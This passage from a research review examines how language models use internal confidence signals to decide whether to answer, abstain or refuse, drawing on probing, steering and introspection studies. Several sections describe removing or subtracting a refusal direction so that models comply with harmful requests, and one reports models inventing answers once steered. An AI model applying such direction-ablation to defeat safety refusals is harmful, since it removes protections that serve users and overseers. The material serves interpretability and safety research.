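Wagner found the opposite when moving from SelfAware to CREPE. Probes trained on SelfAware did nearly as well on CREPE as new probes trained there, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 compared with 0.69 to 0.73. Both were well below the 0.97 or more reached on SelfAware because the signal for false assumptions was weaker. Difference-in-means directions did somewhat better on CREPE, at 0.74 to 0.78, so even the new probes hadn't found all of the signal.

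Retraining a probe takes fairly little labeled data. Srey and colleagues found that probes got most of their benefit from the first 128 to 256 labeled examples. Even if the new probe does well, researchers still have to check for shortcuts, because the new dataset may have its own.

If the new probe does badly, the signal may be absent, but it may also be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The cause can also be a programming error. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a probe on Mistral 7B scored 0.53, and retraining it made no difference. The code had inserted the start-of-text marker twice, and correcting this changed the result.

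## Evidence that models use confidence to decide whether to answer

A probe can show that a signal exists on a new task, but not whether the model acts on it. The strongest evidence that models act on their confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They measured each model's confidence without an option to abstain, then added that option. They then steered Gemma's confidence up and down, and finally told all four models what confidence threshold to use.

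### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options.

A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. The raw probabilities were too high, so the researchers divided each option's score by a constant before converting the scores to probabilities. They used 1,000 other questions to find the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which was extremely overconfident.

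The timing of this measurement matters because an option to abstain takes probability away from the other four options. A model about to abstain will show low confidence in all four answers, so confidence measured while the abstain option is available would predict abstention almost automatically.

### Free abstention

The second phase added a fifth option to the same questions, with instructions for models to pick it if they found no clearly correct answer. Of all the questions, GPT-4o picked this option on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly, and answered 13.4% incorrectly.

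To see what drove the choice, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C·*C* + β_D·*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *C* is the confidence from the first phase, *D* is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, and the βs are constants. A model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, which gives the *indifference point*:

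*C** = −(β₀ + β_D·*D*) / β_C

Kumaran and colleagues estimated from each model's behavior the confidence threshold it uses to decide whether to answer. They put GPT-4o's threshold near 77%, although the coefficients for confidence alone in their supplement imply 56%. Their estimates for the other models range from 38% for Gemma to 74% for DeepSeek.

Confidence predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty, the amount of relevant material a Wikipedia search found, or any feature of the question's wording. GPT-4o therefore wasn't just declining questions that looked hard.

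But GPT-4o did not apply the threshold strictly. It still answered about 27% of the time when its confidence was 20 points below the threshold, and abstained about 27% of the time when it was 20 points above. Confidence alone predicted whether it answered with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit. By contrast, a simple confidence cutoff for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment.

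Something besides confidence also influenced whether the model abstained, at least in Gemma. The researchers recorded Gemma's hidden states just before it answered in the first phase, when it couldn't abstain. After they removed everything that their two measures of confidence explained, the hidden states still predicted its later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers don't know what this extra information is, but it wasn't a better error signal, because a probe for correctness added nothing (0.51).

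### How much accuracy the abstentions gained

GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the 43% of questions it chose to answer when it could abstain. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at about 63.7%, so GPT-4o's choices were only slightly better than random.

An ideal gate would answer the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest first-phase confidence. The last column of the table estimates how accurate its answers would be.

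| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share answered in second phase | Accuracy on those | Ideal gate (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 60% |

The estimate uses the AUROC of each model's confidence on these questions, which was 0.63 to 0.75, and assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. By this estimate, the models achieved between 30% and 50% of the accuracy gain possible from using their confidence. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o from the calibration step. If that figure is the better one, the ideal gate would reach 94% accuracy, and GPT-4o achieved an even smaller share of the possible gain.

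If a wrong answer loses 3 points, GPT-4o would score −452 over the 1,000 questions by answering everything and −102 with the abstentions it chose. That is a large improvement, but abstaining on every question would score 0, and the ideal gate would score about +120.

The prompt may explain part of the shortfall. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one, and a line saying it was better to be safe than sorry. Adding the fifth option also changed which of the four answers GPT-4o ranked highest on 18% of questions, so its accuracy in the second phase partly reflects those changed answers.

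*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a repeat of this phase without the cautionary wording, in which GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72.2% to 34.6%. The wording changed the threshold for abstaining substantially, but in all eight comparisons, and with either prompt, models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on questions they had got right.

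Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Llama may have had a very low confidence threshold for answering, or its confidence may not have affected its decision. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained fairly often. It also applies only to questions that have answers, so it concerns the error signal rather than the answerability signal.

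### Steering confidence up and down

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so in the third phase the researchers steered Gemma. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained, and computed a margin for each:

margin = highest probability among the four answers − probability of abstaining

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, then added or subtracted it on 500 other questions. At full strength, the change was only 6% of the typical size of Gemma's hidden states.

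Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Steering it at full strength towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it at full strength towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0% (both figures are averages over layers 30 to 40). Gemma stayed slightly selective throughout about which questions it answered. Its answers were correct 59.2% of the time when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% of the time when it answered 93%.

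Steering could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing its policy, meaning how readily it abstains at a given level of confidence. The researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it could take, and attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to confidence and 26.2% to policy.

This split is less informative than it seems. The researchers measured the change in "confidence" as the change in the highest answer probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma outputs whichever option is most probable, so this quantity is almost the same as the decision, and we should expect it to account for most of an effect on the decision. It also closely resembles the margin that Nguyen and colleagues used to measure the choice between answering and abstaining.

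The steering direction has a similar problem. The two groups of questions differed in Gemma's confidence in its answer (0.64 against 0.29), but also in its probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). Adding the direction may therefore have pushed Gemma towards or away from the fifth option directly, rather than through its confidence. A direction computed from the first phase, when there was no fifth option, would have made a cleaner test. The experiment shows that a direction related to confidence can control abstention over a wide range, but it is weaker evidence that confidence controls abstention without steering.

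### Telling models which threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the researchers prompted models to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, the chance that their answer was right. Models had to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold and otherwise output "5" to signal that they wanted to consult an all-knowing model. This wording presented abstaining as asking for help, although the models received none. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

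They added the stated threshold *T* to the logistic model and solved for the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out difficulty, which had little effect in GPT-4o, this gives:

*T** = shift + scale × *C*

If a model followed the instruction and its confidence matched *C*, the shift would be 0 and the scale would be 1. A model with 80% confidence would then switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%.

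| Model | Scale | Shift | *T** at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect obedience | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |

GPT-4o abstained too often at every level of confidence. At 54% confidence its *T** was zero, so it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when the instruction amounted to "always answer". This helps explain why it declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. DeepSeek followed the instructed thresholds most closely on average, but its individual decisions were the least consistent.

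In GPT-4o, the stated threshold and first-phase confidence had effects of about the same size on abstention, and each helped predict it when the other was held fixed. This is good evidence that confidence measured in one setting affects decisions in another. Accuracy again rose only slightly, by about 1 percentage point for every ten-point rise in the threshold.

Gemma's result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that the researchers used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced 100% abstention. This choice guaranteed that Gemma would abstain at the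 highest threshold, but not that its confidence would predict which questions it declined at lower ones.

Wang and colleagues gave a similar instruction to models that answered nearly everything whatever the penalty for a mistake. They told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain and avoid the penalty, but this barely changed how often the models abstained. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, whereas a model given only a penalty must first work out what threshold it implies.

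### An extra option draws answers away

If wording can move the threshold this far, a model may abstain on questions it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues tested this with logic problems in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026). The models read a set of statements and judged whether a conclusion was true or false. The researchers then added a third option, "Unknown", although every conclusion was definitely true or false.

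Adding an "Unknown" option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points across DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". But adding "Unknown" made little difference on ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

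When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered these questions and that abstention had become a surface pattern. But guessing would get 50% right, so if the models solved some of the questions and guessed on the rest, they solved only about a third.

In the same data, the abstentions seem to have been quite selective. Without the option to abstain, the models got 79% of the logic problems right. With it, they got 59.5% right and only about 6% wrong, so their accuracy on the problems they answered was 91%. Having the option improves the total score if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 times what a right answer earns. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, and they abstained again in all three repeats on two thirds of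 the problems they had declined. So the option seems to have raised the threshold for answering, but the models still declined mostly the harder problems.

"Unknown" is also an ambiguous label in logic, where it can mean that the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Models that failed to find a proof may have been giving this as their answer, which would make their responses wrong answers rather than abstentions. When asked why they had abstained, the models cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases.

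The extra option had less effect on larger models. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" less often as their size increased.

Prompts can also reduce caution. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, showed four leading models a correlation between using AI and business results that didn't establish cause and effect. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgment in at least 91.7% of replies. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in 6.7% to 18.3%. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationship raised the rate to at least 71.4%. The models could therefore recognize the problem, but they usually didn't mention it unless the prompt encouraged scrutiny.

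### Stated scoring rules

The small open models that Moon tested responded much more to the wording of the prompt than to the threshold in it. Moon stated the threshold using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The table shows how often the 12 main models abstained on 500 short factual questions, with and without the line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain".

| Stated threshold | Without the line | With the line |
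| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

Without the line, abstention even fell as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, models abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. They abstained 55% of the time with a line that allowed them to say "I don't know" and mentioned no threshold.

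The models still chose fairly well which questions to answer. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% of questions and got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. Moon also selected the same number of questions using each model's rating of how likely its answer was to be true, but this was not clearly better. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the models should have answered far more questions. An outside rule based on the same self-ratings, adjusted using graded answers, selected 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers to those were right.

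These models seem to have used information about their own errors, but they didn't use the number in the prompt as their threshold. Training one of them, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 only partly helped. At a threshold of 0.3, which it wasn't trained on, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold got stricter. But at a threshold of 0.75, asking either trained version to reply in a few words made it answer more than 90% of questions.

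In Kumaran and colleagues' study, unlike Moon's, models abstained more as the threshold rose. Those models were much larger than Moon's and chose from a list of answers, and the prompt gave them step-by-step instructions to rate an answer and compare the rating with the threshold. Size alone may not be enough to make a model respond to the threshold. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models in Moon's study, responded to it when the prompt supplied the probability that its answer was right. When the model had to judge that probability itself, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that abstained on every question.

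## Evidence that recognizing an impossible question is not connected to refusing it

When a question has an answer, models act on their confidence to some extent. Du and Hu argue that models fail to do this when no answer can exist, because their recognition that the question is impossible doesn't reach the mechanism they use for refusing. Other researchers describe nearly the opposite problem for questions about people and places, where the signal reaches that mechanism but is misleading.

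### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a model chooses between answering and declining. As Itai and colleagues summarize the work, the model has a circuit that makes it decline by default. Internal features that respond to known entities suppress this circuit and let the model answer. The researchers could cause both refusals and made-up answers by intervening on these parts.

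A language model can make up an answer when its training covered a name but not the requested fact. Suppose a user asks what a famous novelist's grandmother did for a living. The novelist's name activates the known-entity features, which switch off the default refusal, even though the model never learned anything about the grandmother. The model still has to produce a next token, so it writes a plausible occupation. If the novelist had not appeared in its training data, the features would stay inactive and the model would decline to answer.

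In this account, the model acts on its signal, but the signal tracks whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model can recall the fact. This fits the earlier finding that errors resembling correct recall are more common for popular subjects. The account doesn't directly explain why a model would give a value for the cotangent of −540°, since that question involves no person or place.

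### A direction for impossibility

Du and Hu made 800 matched pairs of math questions and 800 of Python questions. Both questions in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has an answer. The impossible math questions include dividing by zero, inverting a matrix that has no inverse, and summing a series whose total grows without limit. The impossible Python expressions cause an error or never finish running.

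Du and Hu gave the questions to 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They wanted a difference-in-means direction that ignored topic, wording and syntax, so they added a step. Using half of the questions, they:

1. found the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable questions vary most
2. removed those directions from every hidden state
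3. used what remained to compute the direction from answerable to impossible questions

They then scored the other half of the questions by how closely the remainder of each hidden state lined up with this direction. The AUROC averaged 0.939 across the 22 combinations of model and subject and ranged from 0.841 to 0.993. Without the removal step, it averaged 0.907. Difficulty doesn't explain the result, because in a separate check the direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.96 but separated hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61.

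The AUROC varies widely around the average from one category to another. In eight models from an earlier round of experiments, it was at least 0.97 for division by zero, 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric functions, such as the cotangent of −540°, and 0.63 to 0.89 for Python expressions like `(1).startswith("1")`. The paper's two opening examples come from the last two categories, which are among the weakest. A model that answers that the cotangent is 0 may therefore have failed to recognize that it is undefined.

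### How close is it to refusal?

Du and Hu compared this direction with one known to control refusals of harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing a single difference-in-means direction largely stops chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Du and Hu built such a safety direction for each model from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

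The impossibility and safety directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087, or an angle of about 85 degrees. Their overlap was still 2 to 13 times what random directions would give.

The safety direction comes from harmful prompts, which look nothing like math questions, so Du and Hu also built a direction from the models' behavior. For each of four models in each subject, they took about 50 impossible questions and computed a difference-in-means direction from the questions the model answered to the ones it flagged as invalid, for instance by writing "undefined". In the six model-subject combinations with the most thorough labeling, this behavior direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety direction. Du and Hu conclude that models have a usable signal that no answer exists, but that the safety-refusal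 pathway isn't aligned to use it.

The paper's data suggest that the signal has some influence on behavior. The four models flagged 184 of 386 impossible questions (48%) without any intervention. The cosine of 0.40 is positive, so the flagged questions scored higher on the impossibility direction, on average, than the answered ones. The true similarity could be higher, because estimating a direction from so few examples adds noise, which tends to lower the cosine. However, some categories might be both easier to recognize and more often described as "undefined" in training text, which would produce a similarity even if the signal didn't cause the flagging.

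### Steering four models

Du and Hu then steered the four models with the impossibility direction. They added it on answerable questions to see whether the models would flag them. They also subtracted it on impossible questions the models had flagged, to see whether the models would answer them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often replies changed than with a random direction of the same size, at the steering strength that worked best.

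| Model | Math, added | Math, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Only Mistral 7B changed by more than 30 points in all four tests. Du and Hu suggest that the other models often broke down before the steering became strong enough to change their replies. For example, 60% of Qwen3 14B's replies were degenerate text at the strength that gave its 21-point effect on math. The samples are also small, such as the 27 questions behind Mistral's 44-point effect on code.

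As with confidence steering in Gemma, these results don't show that models normally rely on the direction. The weakest steering moved hidden states along it by five times their normal spread, and the strongest by 40 times.

The effect only partly extended to reading questions whose passage lacks the answer. Without steering, the four models declined 0, 1, 4 and 2 of about 50 such questions, so subtracting the direction could change very little. Adding it had an effect of 4 to 24 points. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it ended in "Answer:" and didn't offer the option of declining. Lavi and colleagues, whose prompt did offer that option, had far more success steering models on such questions.

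### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers usually teach models to refuse harmful requests during instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training might have put the models' internal direction for refusal far from their direction for impossibility. To check, Du and Hu compared six instruction-tuned models with base models that hadn't had this training.

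The base models already separated impossible math questions from answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.977, and their impossibility and safety directions were already nearly at right angles. From base to tuned model, the cosine between the two directions changed by an average of +0.037, with a range of −0.008 to +0.110. The largest change was in Qwen3 8B, where the cosine started at about zero. So instruction tuning didn't create the separation between the directions, and if anything it slightly reduced it.

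This comparison can't show whether tuning connected impossibility to some other way of declining, because Du and Hu couldn't build the behavior direction for base models. Building it requires replies from a model that follows instructions. One base model, Llama 3.1 70B, refused harmful prompts so rarely that its "safety" direction may reflect only the difference between harmful and harmless text.

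### Does abstention depend on the safety direction?

A near right angle between the impossibility and safety refusal directions would show a missing connection only if models needed the safety direction to decline impossible questions, and they may not. None of the impossible questions used to build the behavior direction drew an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". When the models recognized the problem in their replies, they said the expression was undefined or would raise an error. That is the correct response to the cotangent question and has little in common with refusing to help someone pick a lock. Du and Hu acknowledge that directions they didn't measure could carry other forms of abstention.

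In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan ran a more direct test by removing the safety direction from Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%, but abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge rose from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The model therefore didn't need the safety direction to abstain on these questions.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a wider range of requests in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They built 11 directions for categories including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things a model can't do. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in categories such as incomplete and unsupported requests.

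These removal experiments support Du and Hu's claim that safety refusal differs from recognizing that a question is unanswerable. They also weaken the conclusion that recognizing impossibility isn't connected to abstention. If a model can abstain without the safety direction, an impossibility signal that points away from that direction may still lead to abstention through another mechanism.

### Similar angles, opposite conclusions

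Itai and colleagues seem to contradict Du and Hu. They built directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm in Qwen3 4B, using pairs that share a template, and concluded that the three have a common component. But the cosines were small at the layers where each direction worked best: 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm.

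The last figure is almost the same as the 0.087 that Du and Hu call near-orthogonal. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the disagreement is mostly about whether to emphasize the small overlap or the large remainder. Random directions in Qwen3 4B rarely have a cosine above 0.04, so these directions do overlap, but at a cosine of 0.19, only about 4% of each direction's squared length lies along the other.

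Although this overlap was small, subtracting the direction for one category could also change behavior in another. Subtracting the harm direction made Qwen3 4B less likely to abstain when it lacked knowledge. In one example, the model didn't recall a film character called Susie Trenton, but with the harm direction subtracted, it made up an actress who had supposedly played her. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction also reduced refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on missing knowledge but barely affected refusals of harmful requests, which fits its smaller cosine with the harm direction.

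Two other studies found much more overlap. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for missing evidence, unsolvable math problems and false premises. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, and the researchers extracted the component that the directions had most in common. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set contains a question about something fictional or unverifiable, a request for something sensitive, and two answerable versions of these.

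The table shows the cosine between each study's direction for unanswerable questions and its direction for safety refusal.

| Study | Unanswerable questions | Models | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aaliyan | Beyond the model's knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 |
| Du and Hu, with removal step | Impossible math and code | 11 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Du and Hu, without removal step | Impossible math and code | 11 | 0.06 to 0.78 |
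| Itai and colleagues | Fictional entities | Qwen3 4B | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problems, false premises | 3 | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Fictional or unverifiable subjects | 6 | 0.70 to 0.79 |

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the high overlap in Son and colleagues' study. They kept a set of four prompts only if all six models refused the two that called for refusal and answered the other two. Both of their directions therefore separate prompts the models are about to refuse from prompts they are about to answer. The part that the two directions share favors words such as "sorry" and "regret". Son and colleagues interpret this as a model first committing to refuse and later settling on a reason. But their selection excluded the cases that matter most here, where a model recognizes that it can't answer and answers anyway. They also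 reported the cosine at the layer where it was highest, while Aaliyan's figure is an average over all layers.

Without Du and Hu's removal step, their average cosine rises from 0.087 to 0.240, which is higher than any of Itai and colleagues' figures. Du and Hu attribute about 80% of that larger overlap to the 100 directions they removed, which they describe as reflecting topic, format and syntax. But those 100 directions alone separate impossible from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.890, even though the pairs match in operation and length, so removing them also discards some information about impossibility. Before the removal, the safety direction also separates the two kinds of math question, with an average AUROC of 0.834.

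How researchers build the safety direction may also matter. Du and Hu followed a method that originally used harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections rather than matched pairs. Itai and colleagues found that steering with directions built from separate collections had consistently less effect than steering with directions built from matched templates.

The angle also differs between models, so measuring it in one does not reliably predict it in another. Without the removal step, the cosine for code questions was 0.78 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.06 in Llama 3.3 70B, with the same questions and method.

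### A right angle doesn't rule out a connection

Cosine similarity compares two directions at one point in the model. It doesn't measure whether later layers use one to produce the other. For example, a model could represent the language of a question and the language of its reply along directions at right angles, and its later layers could still make it reply in the language of the question.

Lim and colleagues subtracted their shared abstention direction while three models processed 100 harmful requests. The models then did not refuse 72% to 100% of the requests, compared with almost none before the subtraction, even though the direction came entirely from harmless questions. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had little effect.

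They then removed the abstention direction's linear overlap with the safety direction, leaving the two at right angles. Subtracting this version had a much weaker effect than subtracting the original in Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it still switched off safety refusal, and the model answered 87% of the harmful requests, compared with 88% for the original direction.

The two directions also produced different replies when the researchers added them. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra), Llama with the abstention direction said there was no record of such a person. With the safety direction, it said it couldn't provide information on that. So two directions can have distinct meanings and still both affect whether the model answers.

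The steering was very strong in Llama and Qwen, where the added vector was 65% as long as a typical hidden state. Steering this strong may have disrupted processing in ways that ordinary variation along the direction wouldn't. In Gemma, the vector was only 5% as long as a typical hidden state, and the share of harmful replies still rose from at most 3% to 94%.

Du and Hu's steering results are also evidence against a complete disconnection between recognizing an impossible question and refusing it. Adding the impossibility direction made models flag questions as invalid, so later layers must be able to turn that direction into behavior. At its normal strength, the direction often has too little effect, perhaps because the connection is weak or because the models need a very strong signal before they will say that a question has no answer.

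Comparing each question's natural score on the impossibility direction with the model's reply would help distinguish these explanations. If the connection is weak, the share of questions that models flag should rise only slowly with the score. If the threshold is too high, models should flag nearly all the questions above some high score and almost none below it. Changing the prompt would also help, because Du and Hu's math and code prompts asked for a concise answer and didn't mention that there might not be one. Adding one sentence that allowed the reply "unanswerable" greatly changed Flan-UL2's behavior on reading questions. If a similar sentence did the same for impossible cotangents, a missing connection would be a poor explanation for the original failure.

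## Whether a model's stated confidence reads its internal signal

The easiest way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask how confident it is. This requires no probe, works on closed models, and gives users a number they can compare with a threshold for asking for help. But the number can be accurate without coming from the model's internal error signal.

Suppose a model gives a little-known professor's birthday and says it is 30% confident. It may have based that number on a hidden state that reflects how well it recalled the date. It may instead have judged from the question alone, since models seldom know such birthdays. Or training may have taught it to write low numbers after questions about obscure people, whatever it recalls. All three methods would give a reasonable number on most questions like this one. The first would give a different number from the other two when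 the model knows this professor's birthday, or when it doesn't know the answer to a question that sounds ordinary.

### What counts as introspection

Everything a model writes depends on its hidden states, even a judgment that an outsider could make, so researchers need a stricter test of whether a report describes an internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists four criteria. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that changing the state would change the report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may fail this criterion, because it could have learned the sentence in training. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must internally represent that it is in the state before reporting it. A model would fail this criterion if it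 said "I am thinking about love" only because something pushed it towards the word "love".

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker criterion, counting a report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. They reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times. But they accept a case where Gemini judged from its own text that its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, was low.

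In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a causal link between an internal state and a report of it isn't enough for introspection. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly report a fever, but you haven't introspected. They also require privileged access, which they define as a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

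In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then said whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text, and none did better than guessing. Temperature is an unusually hard case, though, because it affects how the software picks a token after the model has computed its scores, so the hidden states don't contain it. Confidence could be in the hidden states, so this failure is weak evidence about confidence.

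In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) look for both privileged access and a second-order computation, one that represents the internal state as a state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grows too large. Such a rule could be reliable, but it would be a simple alarm that doesn't represent the state as a state.

Part of this dispute depends on how a developer plans to use the model's stated confidence. If the developer only wants the model to ask for help at the right moments, a simple alarm connected to the error signal would be enough. Privileged access matters when the developer could use a second model as a checker, because a first model without privileged access may add nothing to what the checker reports.

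### A confidence rating prepared in advance

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model's stated confidence is based on an internal state. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer and a request to rate its confidence, then investigated when the model formed the rating. Gemma might work out the rating only when it has to write it, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result later.

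Steering Gemma with a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break after the answer changed its confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating also worked, but mostly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break did not change the rating. The order of these effects suggests that Gemma evaluates the answer early and passes the result forward.

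The researchers then replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which cut the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state only at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence.

A third experiment swapped hidden states between questions. When the line-break state from a low-confidence question replaced that of a high-confidence one, the model's confidence rating fell, even though the question's text hadn't changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect, so the drop wasn't just a result of disrupting the model. The line-break states also explained a substantial part of the variation in ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not.

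These results satisfy the grounding and internality criteria, but they don't establish privileged access. The state at the line break forms after Gemma has processed both the question and the answer, so it could contain an early judgment of whether the answer fits, which an outside reader could also make from the same text. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

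*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study of abstention, compared four models' stated confidence with confidence computed from their token probabilities. To measure stated confidence, the researchers showed each model the question again with its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would later decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and question difficulty.

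The researchers also trained linear probes on Gemma's hidden state just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the probability measure. Of that 39%, 27 percentage points were variance that the probability measure didn't explain. Hidden states at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted almost nothing.

The researchers interpret stated confidence as a self-evaluation that feeds into the decision to abstain. But stated confidence could also predict abstention well and errors poorly because the model tends to hedge on certain kinds of question, both rating itself lower and abstaining more often on them. The researchers controlled for broad features of the questions' wording, which makes this explanation less likely, but ten summary numbers per question can't capture every such tendency.

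### Could another model do as well?

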